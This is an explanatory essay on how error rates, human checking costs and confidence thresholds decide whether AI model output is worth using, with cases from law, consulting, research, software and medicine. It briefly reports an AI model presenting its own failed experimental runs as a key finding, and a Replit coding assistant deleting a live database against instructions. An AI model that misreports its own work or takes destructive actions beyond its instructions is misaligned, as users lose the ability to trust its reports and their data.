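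Their measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a person is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% sure of another 50, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 15 points.

People had a much larger calibration error than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

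Newer models can sometimes give a useful confidence figure when asked. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 99 trivia questions. When they compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 95% of the time. That result is far better than the one Pandey and colleagues got from a small Apple model, but it rests on only eight or nine errors per model. Meyer and colleagues warn that a precise number can also make people trust an answer too much.

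In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it gave written reasoning, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. Experience gave limited protection, because when participants saw only the AI's label, tutors still followed wrong labels 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

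Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion may help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts on which a model had low confidence. Displays that included the AI's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only search results and a list of evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, possibly because the evidence was sometimes sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

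*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions about which a model was unsure, 46 of which it answered correctly. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate on those 46 questions. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the other 76, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more than half the time. A company that sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers would therefore lose much of the benefit of their review if it also showed them the AI's answers.

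In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. Some participants checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Visiting more websites did not reliably make people more accurate, apparently because the chatbot's answer had already influenced how they read the sites.

### Which errors readers miss

Readers find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one image, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The reasoning either left out an important step, contradicted itself, included an invented detail, or had no flaws.

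| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 61% of readers missed the omissions, even though the question had prompted them to look for errors. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. AI models asked to find the same errors also had the most trouble with omissions.

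Omissions were also the most common type of error in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six models. Advice that leaves out an important exception could therefore be more dangerous than advice that invents a fact, because omissions are more common and harder to spot. However, the experiment concerned moral judgments about pictures, and readers may disagree about which steps those require. A missing step might be more obvious in a recipe or a tax form.

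Readers also reported errors that were not there, and these false alarms make up a larger share of reports when errors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 explanations have a missing step and the rest are flawless. At the observed reporting rates, readers would flag 39 of the faulty explanations and about 140 of the good ones, so only 22% of their reports would be right. If just 10 of the 1,000 were faulty, about 2.5% of reports would be right. People who keep finding nothing wrong with the answers they question may reasonably stop questioning answers.

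People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations written in hedged language, with words such as "might" and "possibly", and in 40.5% of those written in confident language. Their trust in the AI was about the same in both cases. The averages are too low to cover only faulty explanations, so they seem to include flawless ones, and part of the difference could be fewer false alarms with confident language. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also helped to hide real errors.

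### Whether the person saw the error

The same error rate can produce algorithm aversion or overreliance, depending on how many of the errors people notice. When Park and colleagues showed people faulty reasoning, those who reported an error gave the AI an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who did not gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for flawless reasoning. The researchers could not control who noticed errors, so people who were less trusting from the start may have been more likely to report them. However, Jones's experiments controlled who received feedback, and there too a bad record reduced reliance only when people could see it.

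How reliable a system seems therefore depends on its error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user notices, at least if the user rarely mistakes correct output for errors. Suppose a map app gives an inaccurate arrival time on 3% of trips, and the driver always notices. An assistant is wrong 2% of the time, but its user notices only 40% of the errors. The user sees an error rate of 0.8% and unknowingly accepts wrong answers 1.2% of the time. Someone who uses both will think the assistant is almost four times as reliable as the map app, although its true error rate is two-thirds of the app's and its errors may do more harm.

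By the same arithmetic, trust can increase even when a system has not improved. If more confident wording reduced the share of errors that users notice from 50% to 40%, the error rate they see would fall from 1% to 0.8%, while the number of errors they accept without noticing would rise by a fifth. A developer who measured only user satisfaction could mistake this for progress.

People who notice an error also need a better alternative before they stop relying on the system. In the forecasting experiments, they could choose a human forecaster instead. The unsure participants in Jones's experiments had only their own doubtful answer, and most of them followed an assistant even after seeing it fail four times in a row. People often consult a chatbot because they, too, do not know the answer.

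How people learn of an error may matter too. The Copenhagen radiology staff had an expert who could spot their program's mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career may wait months for the result and then not know whether bad advice caused it. Lawyers who cited invented court cases in their filings often learned of the mistake from an opponent or a judge.

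## What checking an assistant's work costs in practice

Checking an assistant's work takes anywhere from a few seconds to as long as doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a court case exists, and a programmer can run a script to see whether it got faster. But finding out whether a legal argument is sound takes much of the knowledge and effort that the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary. In many public failures, the user skipped the check, and an opponent, a judge or a reader did it instead.

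### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His quarterly count fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

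These numbers do not give an error rate, because the database has no count of the filings that people wrote with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings in the third quarter, 376 cases would be one in 266. If there were 10 million, it would be one in 26,600. Even with that total, the rate would cover only exposed errors. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he tracks court decisions, not all false citations. A filing enters the database only if somebody notices the fabrication, a judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor finds that decision.

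The same problem affects comparisons between countries. When the database held 1,600 cases, 1,116 came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to get, so American lawyers are not necessarily more careless. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Lee discusses what such a total can show in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

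Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the total.

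The counts for the most recent quarters are probably incomplete, though. On 17 May 2026 the database held 1,455 cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database by that day. Charlotin would have found about 175 of them after that day, and he will presumably find more from the autumn.

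Tests of legal research tools give much higher figures. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools designed to retrieve real legal documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers to test questions. A lawyer may ask dozens of questions while preparing one filing. Some of the difference must come from lawyers who catch errors before they file, and some from errors that judges and opponents never notice. The database cannot show how much comes from each.

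### How the check failed in Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case in the database began as an injury claim against the airline Avianca, which asked a federal court in New York to dismiss it. The claimant's lawyers had trouble finding federal cases with their limited legal research subscription, so one of them used ChatGPT. The resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, complete with quotations and internal citations.

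Court records show that the lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court.

The claimant's lawyers could still have withdrawn the citations with few consequences. Instead they stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion. In summarizing the case, Charlotin stresses that the judge punished them for "doubling down" as well as for the original mistake.

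The user could have done this check with far less work than anyone else. One successful search confirms that a case exists, while an opponent who suspects a case was invented may have to search several databases without finding it before telling a judge. In a January 2026 ruling, the New York judge Linda Kevins complained that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks points out, often because they cannot get a lawyer. These people are also the least likely to have a subscription to a legal database or to know how to use one.

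### Real sources, wrong claims

Invented cases are among the easiest legal errors to catch. Hicks, who works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers free tools for checking citations against court records, describes a range of mistakes from fake cases to arguments that "quietly hurt the client". A program can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the claim, and has to know the area of law to tell whether relying on it was wise.

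A Delaware dispute shows how an error can survive a partial check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a decision of 13 November 2026 in *Leiske v. Kidd*. A lawyer had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left in the false statements of law. Software that looks for fabricated quotations would have found nothing left to match, although the brief still misstated the law.

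Researchers face the same difficulty. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and climate change, and read in the summary that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper did not study memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) admits that he would not have spotted the error if the paper had been someone else's. He says that assistants have since almost stopped giving him references that do not exist, and that they now give him real sources with inflated claims, such as a correlation presented as a cause.

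Illingworth estimates that he needs about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. These are one careful user's guesses, but they give a rough idea of the time involved. A summary with ten figures would take 20 minutes to check at the faster rate and 100 minutes at the slower one. The faster check would have caught the 27%. He would often need the slower one to catch a correlation presented as a cause, so checking can take longer even as the number of errors falls.

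### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained false references. The report reviewed an automated system for penalising people on unemployment benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid A$440,000 for it and published it in July. In October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, had found about 20 errors in the report. They included references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

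Rudge told the news agency that he became suspicious as soon as he saw a book attributed to a colleague, because he had never heard of it and the subject was outside her field. Like Illingworth, he recognised the error because he happened to know the truth. The false references had already passed Deloitte's review and the department's.

Deloitte gave up the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its team had used a language model. It did not confirm that AI had caused the errors. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

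That may well be true, because a sound recommendation can have a false footnote. But clients pay consultants partly to avoid repeating the research, and references let them check a few points and trust the rest. A reader who finds one invented source has to check all the others. The refund therefore does not measure the full loss from the errors, since it did not pay for the time of Rudge or anyone else who went back through the report.

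### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. Its staff chose tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

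The faults reviewers described in the October round differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but when it designed a graphic, it included so much information that the chart no longer communicated well. An experienced designer would see that immediately. GPT-6 Astra made a less visible mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

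Someone who read only the write-up of that experiment would have had no reason to doubt its false result. To catch the mistake, the reviewer had to check the experiment's setup and know that a short limit can produce empty answers. A person with the skill to do that could probably have run the pilot too.

The work left for a reviewer can exceed the share the model got wrong. If a model scores 65% on a task with 20 requirements, it has missed seven, but the reviewer has to check all 20 to find them. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had handed it in, and that a human still has to evaluate and fix each mistake, though they consider such drafts potentially helpful. Epoch measured whether the models could replace an employee's work, so its results don't show whether correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing.

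Basic chart-making is evidently one task where an assistant is worth using even though someone has to check its work. Epoch dropped the task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Basic charts suit partial automation because an employee can compare a chart with the data and ask for another if it is wrong.

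### Programmers and their reviewers

Experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools in an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and for each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

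Checking accounted for some of the lost time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time judging code they then threw away. METR's screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes.

The tools have changed a great deal since then, and the 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results:

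| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks that developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, and that its figures understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. The missing tasks were therefore probably those where AI helped most. METR had also cut the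 pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR's newest experiment avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure whether either assistant beats working alone. The task is also unusually easy to check. A participant can run the program and read the time, though they still have to confirm that the faster version trains the model properly.

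Most code needs a more demanding check, because other people will maintain it. At many companies, a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this stage using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

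Suppose a programmer used to spend six hours on a change and a colleague spent one hour reviewing it. With an agent, the programmer needs two hours per change and submits three in the time one used to take. The colleague now has three hours of reviewing to do, or more if the changes are harder to follow. A trial that timed only the programmer would record a threefold speedup. The later METR figures have this limitation, since they cover only the developer's own time.

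### Clinicians who review every note

Medicine offers the best evidence on routine checking, because a clinician is supposed to review every note that an AI scribe drafts from a recorded consultation. But *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, found that few studies measure the editing burden. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At 20 patients a day, editing would take an hour and a half.

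The time spent checking is worthwhile only if writing the note without help would take longer, and in ordinary practice it apparently does. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes. The researchers compared changes in working time between adopters and non-adopters. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record system overall.

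The time clinicians spend correcting a draft in the record system counts as documentation time, so the result should already include most of the review. It is the strongest evidence here that an assistant can save time even when a professional has to check everything it writes. The saving is modest, about 48 seconds per patient for a clinician who sees 20 patients in eight hours. The clinicians also chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to adopt one.

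*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a smaller study, covers 248 notes drafted by a scribe, with a median length of 168 words. Doctors typically added 50 words and deleted none, so they spent far more effort filling gaps than removing false statements. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or the doctors may not have noticed them. Some of the additions may also have been things that nobody said aloud during the consultation.

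The researchers estimated the review time from reading speed instead of measuring it. Reading all the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. At the typing speed they assumed, adding the missing words would take another 5.8 hours, while typing all the final notes from scratch would take 17.4. The scribe would therefore cut the work by about half. But reading a draft once is a weak check, because the doctor also has to remember what the patient said and notice what is missing. The comparison also assumes that doctors would otherwise type notes of the same length. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access used the scribe, and the others may have found it did not save time.

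Editing records can't show how carefully people read. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes for which the scribe software had recorded no edits. Some clinicians had probably read the draft and approved it unchanged, while others may have ignored it, or pasted it into the patient's record and corrected it there. The researchers could not tell these cases apart, and a clinician who approved a note without reading it would also have left no edits. When clinicians did edit a note, the researchers could not tell whether a change protected the patient or just suited the clinician's style.

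Human review catches many errors, but not all of them. *For the record* cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures may not apply to scribes, because speech recognition software of that kind only transcribes what it hears, while a scribe also decides what to include. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, as Park and colleagues found with moral reasoning.

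### Checks that come with the outcome

People who use a map or an online shop rarely set aside time for checking, because they can check much of the result when they arrive or open the parcel. This takes almost no extra time and doesn't require them to understand traffic forecasting or warehouse software. If a driver asked an assistant 20 factual questions and looked up every answer, the checking would take 40 minutes at Illingworth's figure of two minutes per answer.

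People who rely on the product also learn of its errors from the outcome, usually within hours or days. Drivers and shoppers therefore get the kind of feedback that reduced people's reliance on bad assistants in Jones's experiments. Readers of the Deloitte report got no such feedback. If Rudge had not read it, the invented references might still be there, and the government would have no new reason to doubt its consultants.

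Conventional software also needs someone to check it in advance when the outcome would reveal an error too late, as when the bridge at Snow Creek collapsed, or would not reveal it, as when a shopper receives the right parcel but is charged the wrong price.

People can also check some of an assistant's work by trying it. A cook soon finds out whether a recipe works, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it on a row whose answer they already know. An assistant can be wrong fairly often at such tasks and still save time, as long as failed attempts do no damage. This helps explain why programmers, who can run much of what they ask for, have adopted agents so readily that METR struggled to find people willing to work without them.

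Users can make other answers easier to check by asking for evidence they can compare with the source. Illingworth asks the assistant for the source of every figure and the exact sentence that supports it, so he only has to find one line instead of searching a whole paper. He still opens the source, because the assistant can invent the sentence too. Links alone help less, since many links in Google's AI Overviews do not fully support the answer even when it is correct. Users can't find an exception the assistant left out by checking a quotation, so those who need to know about exceptions still have to read the source or ask someone who has.

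## Calculating the error rate a use can bear

How accurate an assistant has to be depends on what a right answer is worth, what a wrong one costs, and how easily the user can tell them apart. Rough numbers are enough to calculate a limit, as long as the amounts share a unit such as euros or minutes:

- e is the assistant's error rate, as a share of its answers.
- b is the gain from a right answer, compared with the best alternative.
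- L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, compared with the same alternative.
- c is the cost of checking an answer.
- d is the share of wrong answers that the check catches.

The best alternative might be a search engine, a colleague or doing without an answer. A driver who could get the same directions from a map gains almost nothing by asking an assistant, so b is close to zero even though the directions are useful.

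### Using answers without checking them

Someone who acts on every answer gains b when it is right and loses L when it is wrong. The average gain per answer is

(1 − e) × b − e × L

which is positive when

e < b / (b + L)

Suppose a tourist asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. A good recommendation is worth 1 point more than picking a place on the street, and a bad one is worth 5 points less. The tourist breaks even at an error rate of 1/6, or about 17%, so that is the highest rate this use can bear. At an error rate of 10% the tourist gains 0.4 points per question on average, and at 20% loses 0.2.

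Suppose a lawyer wants a case to cite in a filing. A correct citation saves €50 of research time, while a false one costs €10,000 in fines, extra work and lost clients. The limit is 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. An assistant that got 2% of citations wrong would cost the lawyer an average of €151 per citation. The numbers in both examples are illustrations, not estimates.

The limit depends only on the ratio of L, the harm done by a wrong answer, to b, the good done by a right one. A user who cannot put a number on either may still be able to estimate the ratio. If a wrong answer would do about 20 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the limit is 1/21, or just under 5%.

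### When checking pays

A check costs c every time, whether or not the answer is wrong. If it catches an error, the user goes back to the alternative and has lost only the cost of the check. The average gain becomes

(1 − e) × b − c − e × (1 − d) × L

This is better than unchecked use when the losses avoided exceed the cost of the check:

e > c / (d × L)

It is better than not using the assistant at all when

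e < (b − c) / (b + (1 − d) × L)

Suppose checking a citation costs the lawyer €5 and catches 95% of the false ones. Checking saves money once the error rate exceeds 5/9,500, or about 0.05%, and using the assistant with checking is worthwhile up to an error rate of 45/550, or about 8%.

| Assistant's error rate | Lawyer's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Use citations without checking |
| 0.05% to 8% | Check every citation |
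| Above 8% | Do the research another way |

At an error rate of 2%, the lawyer now gains €34 per citation instead of losing €151. At rates between 0.05% and 0.5%, unchecked use would still be better than doing the research another way, but checking would be better still.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses a similar choice and finds that a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the worker between not using the AI, using it and checking its output, and using it without checking. A lawyer whose assistant's error rate fell from 9% to 7% would go from avoiding it to using it for everything.

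The limit depends heavily on how good the check is. If the lawyer only looks up whether each case exists, and half of the errors cite real cases that do not support the argument, d falls from 0.95 to 0.5 and the limit for checked use falls from 8% to 0.9%. Reading each case closely might catch 99% of errors, but if it took €40 of the lawyer's time, the limit would be 6.7%, lower than the 8% for the cheaper check. If reading a case cost €60, the check would cost more than the assistant saved, so using the assistant would lose money even if it made no mistakes.

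A second check is worth its cost only if it catches enough errors that the first one missed. If a second €5 check raised the lawyer's catch rate from 95% to 99%, it would be worth paying for only at error rates above 1.25%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for systems in which one AI component passes work to another.

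These formulas leave out false alarms. If the lawyer also rejected 10% of the good citations, that would cost almost €5 per citation on average, about as much as the check itself.

### How sure an assistant should be before it answers

The same costs also determine when an assistant should decline a question. If the probability that its answer is right is p, and the user will not check it, answering is better than declining when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × L, or

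p > L / (b + L)

The assistant should therefore be more than 83% sure before it recommends the restaurant and more than 99.5% sure before it gives the lawyer a citation.

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the machine should decline whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for declining, the machine should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine does not need the exact probability, because it should answer whether that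 probability is 88% or 96%.

A test can reward the same behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose

t / (1 − t)

points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If t is set to L/(b + L), the penalty is simply L/b, the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. That would be 5 points for the restaurant and 200 for the citation. A test that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer suits only uses where an error does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good.

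Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the product and the people using it. They suggest stating the threshold in the instructions instead, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. An assistant could similarly ask what the user plans to do with the answer.

The threshold applies to each answer, so an assistant that follows it will usually have a lower error rate than the limit allows. Suppose it assigns half its restaurant recommendations a 99% chance of being right and the rest an 85% chance, and these estimates are accurate. Every recommendation passes the 83% threshold, which allows a 17% error rate, but only 8% are wrong.

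Sometimes nobody can say how bad it is for the system to decline a question. A clinic, for example, may be unable to weigh a missed disease against ten minutes of a doctor's time. It could instead set a maximum error rate for the answers the system gives, and have the system answer as many questions as possible within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of rule, in which the system answers when its expected loss is low enough and declines otherwise.

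These calculations require accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. If an assistant's stated confidence in its citations is 99.6% but only 97% of them are right, they will pass the lawyer's threshold and cost €251.50 per unchecked citation.

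### Tasks with many steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without error only about 60% of the time. To complete all 50 without error 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of 99.98% per step, or one error in about 5,000 steps.

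| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from an agent's accuracy per step and calculate how long a task it can manage. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success falls to half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% after about 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single questions can therefore let an agent manage tasks ten times as long.

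Real agents do not fit these assumptions well. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models tasks of different lengths that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was twice as long. A company that measures 99% accuracy per step on short tasks may therefore get lower accuracy on long ones.

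When errors cluster, more runs are perfect, but the failures are worse. At a 1% error rate, a 50-step run contains half an error on average. If errors always came in groups of five within the same run, about 90% of runs would have none, compared with about 60% if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as only a useful starting assumption.

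The kind of work also matters. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models and gave credit for partly finished tasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long a task today's agents can complete 99% of the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2026, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task of about 12 hours, but an 80% chance only for tasks of a little over one hour (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Extrapolating to 99% requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

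Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the task length for a 99% success rate is about 1/70 of the length for 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 99% length would be about ten minutes. Ord dropped the assumption in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton found that a curve in which the risk falls as a task goes on fitted the data better. With the typical value given for this curve in Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the 99% length for Opus 4.6 would be less than one minute. METR's curve fits about as well, but the two curves' predictions of the 99% length differ by a factor of 20.

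METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring 99% reliability properly would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Anyone who needs that level of reliability will have to test the agent on their own work.

### Which steps to check

Most of an agent's steps do no lasting harm if they go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside its own workspace: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A user who had to approve those two actions could have prevented the damage without watching the other 96.

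A developer can therefore apply the cost formulas to actions that are hard to undo and ignore most others. Instructions alone may not protect the user. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. A program that blocks deletions until a person approves them would be a stronger safeguard.

Checks along the way can also save time. Suppose an agent takes one minute per step on a 50-step task and gets 99% of steps right. If a person checks only at the end and restarts the agent after any error, the task takes 83 minutes of agent time on average. If the person checks every ten steps and has the agent redo only the faulty part, it takes 55 minutes. The person makes about four more checks on average, so checking every ten steps saves time overall if a check takes less than seven minutes.

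Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed model of this kind, which calculates when a user should check an agent's work. Checking every step would have been tedious, and one person in an earlier part of the study said, "I'd rather do it myself." In a test with 48 people, who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, checking at the calculated points took 13.5% less time than checking at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it.

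### Where the calculation can mislead

A published error rate is an average over many questions, but a user needs the error rate for the question they are asking. Suppose an assistant gets 0.1% of restaurant questions wrong in large cities and 20% wrong in villages, and 10% of questions are about villages. Its average error rate is about 2%, far below the tourist's limit of 17%, yet a tourist in a village would do better to ignore the assistant.

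In METR's results, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. But it always succeeded on roughly a third of those tasks and always failed on another third, so the 50% average described few of them well. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could use it for those with little risk.

Proving that the rate is low enough to stop checking is expensive too. The lawyer should stop only if fewer than about 0.05% of citations are false. By the rule of three, showing this requires checking about 5,700 citations without finding an error, at a cost of €28,500. Even if the assistant never made a mistake, the lawyer would have to leave another 5,700 citations unchecked to recover that cost, and an update to the assistant could make the test outdated before then.

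A model's stated confidence cannot replace this work. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that when a model's error rate is e, detecting a gap of similar size between its confidence and its accuracy takes at least on the order of 1/e answers whose correctness is known. At an error rate of 0.05%, that is about 2,000 answers. Without any such answers, neither the model's own signals nor another model's assessment can establish whether the gap exists, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce the same signals. This is a worst-case result, so confidence can still help in choosing which answers to check first. In Wang's tests, more confident answers were more often right.

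An average estimated from a sample can also miss rare disasters. Suppose most wrong answers to a health question cost €10, but one in 10,000 costs €10 million. The average loss is about €1,010, almost all of it from the rare case. After seeing 1,000 wrong answers, a company would have about a 90% chance of not having seen the rare case, and would then estimate L at €10. If b were €10, the company would set the limit at 50% instead of about 1%.

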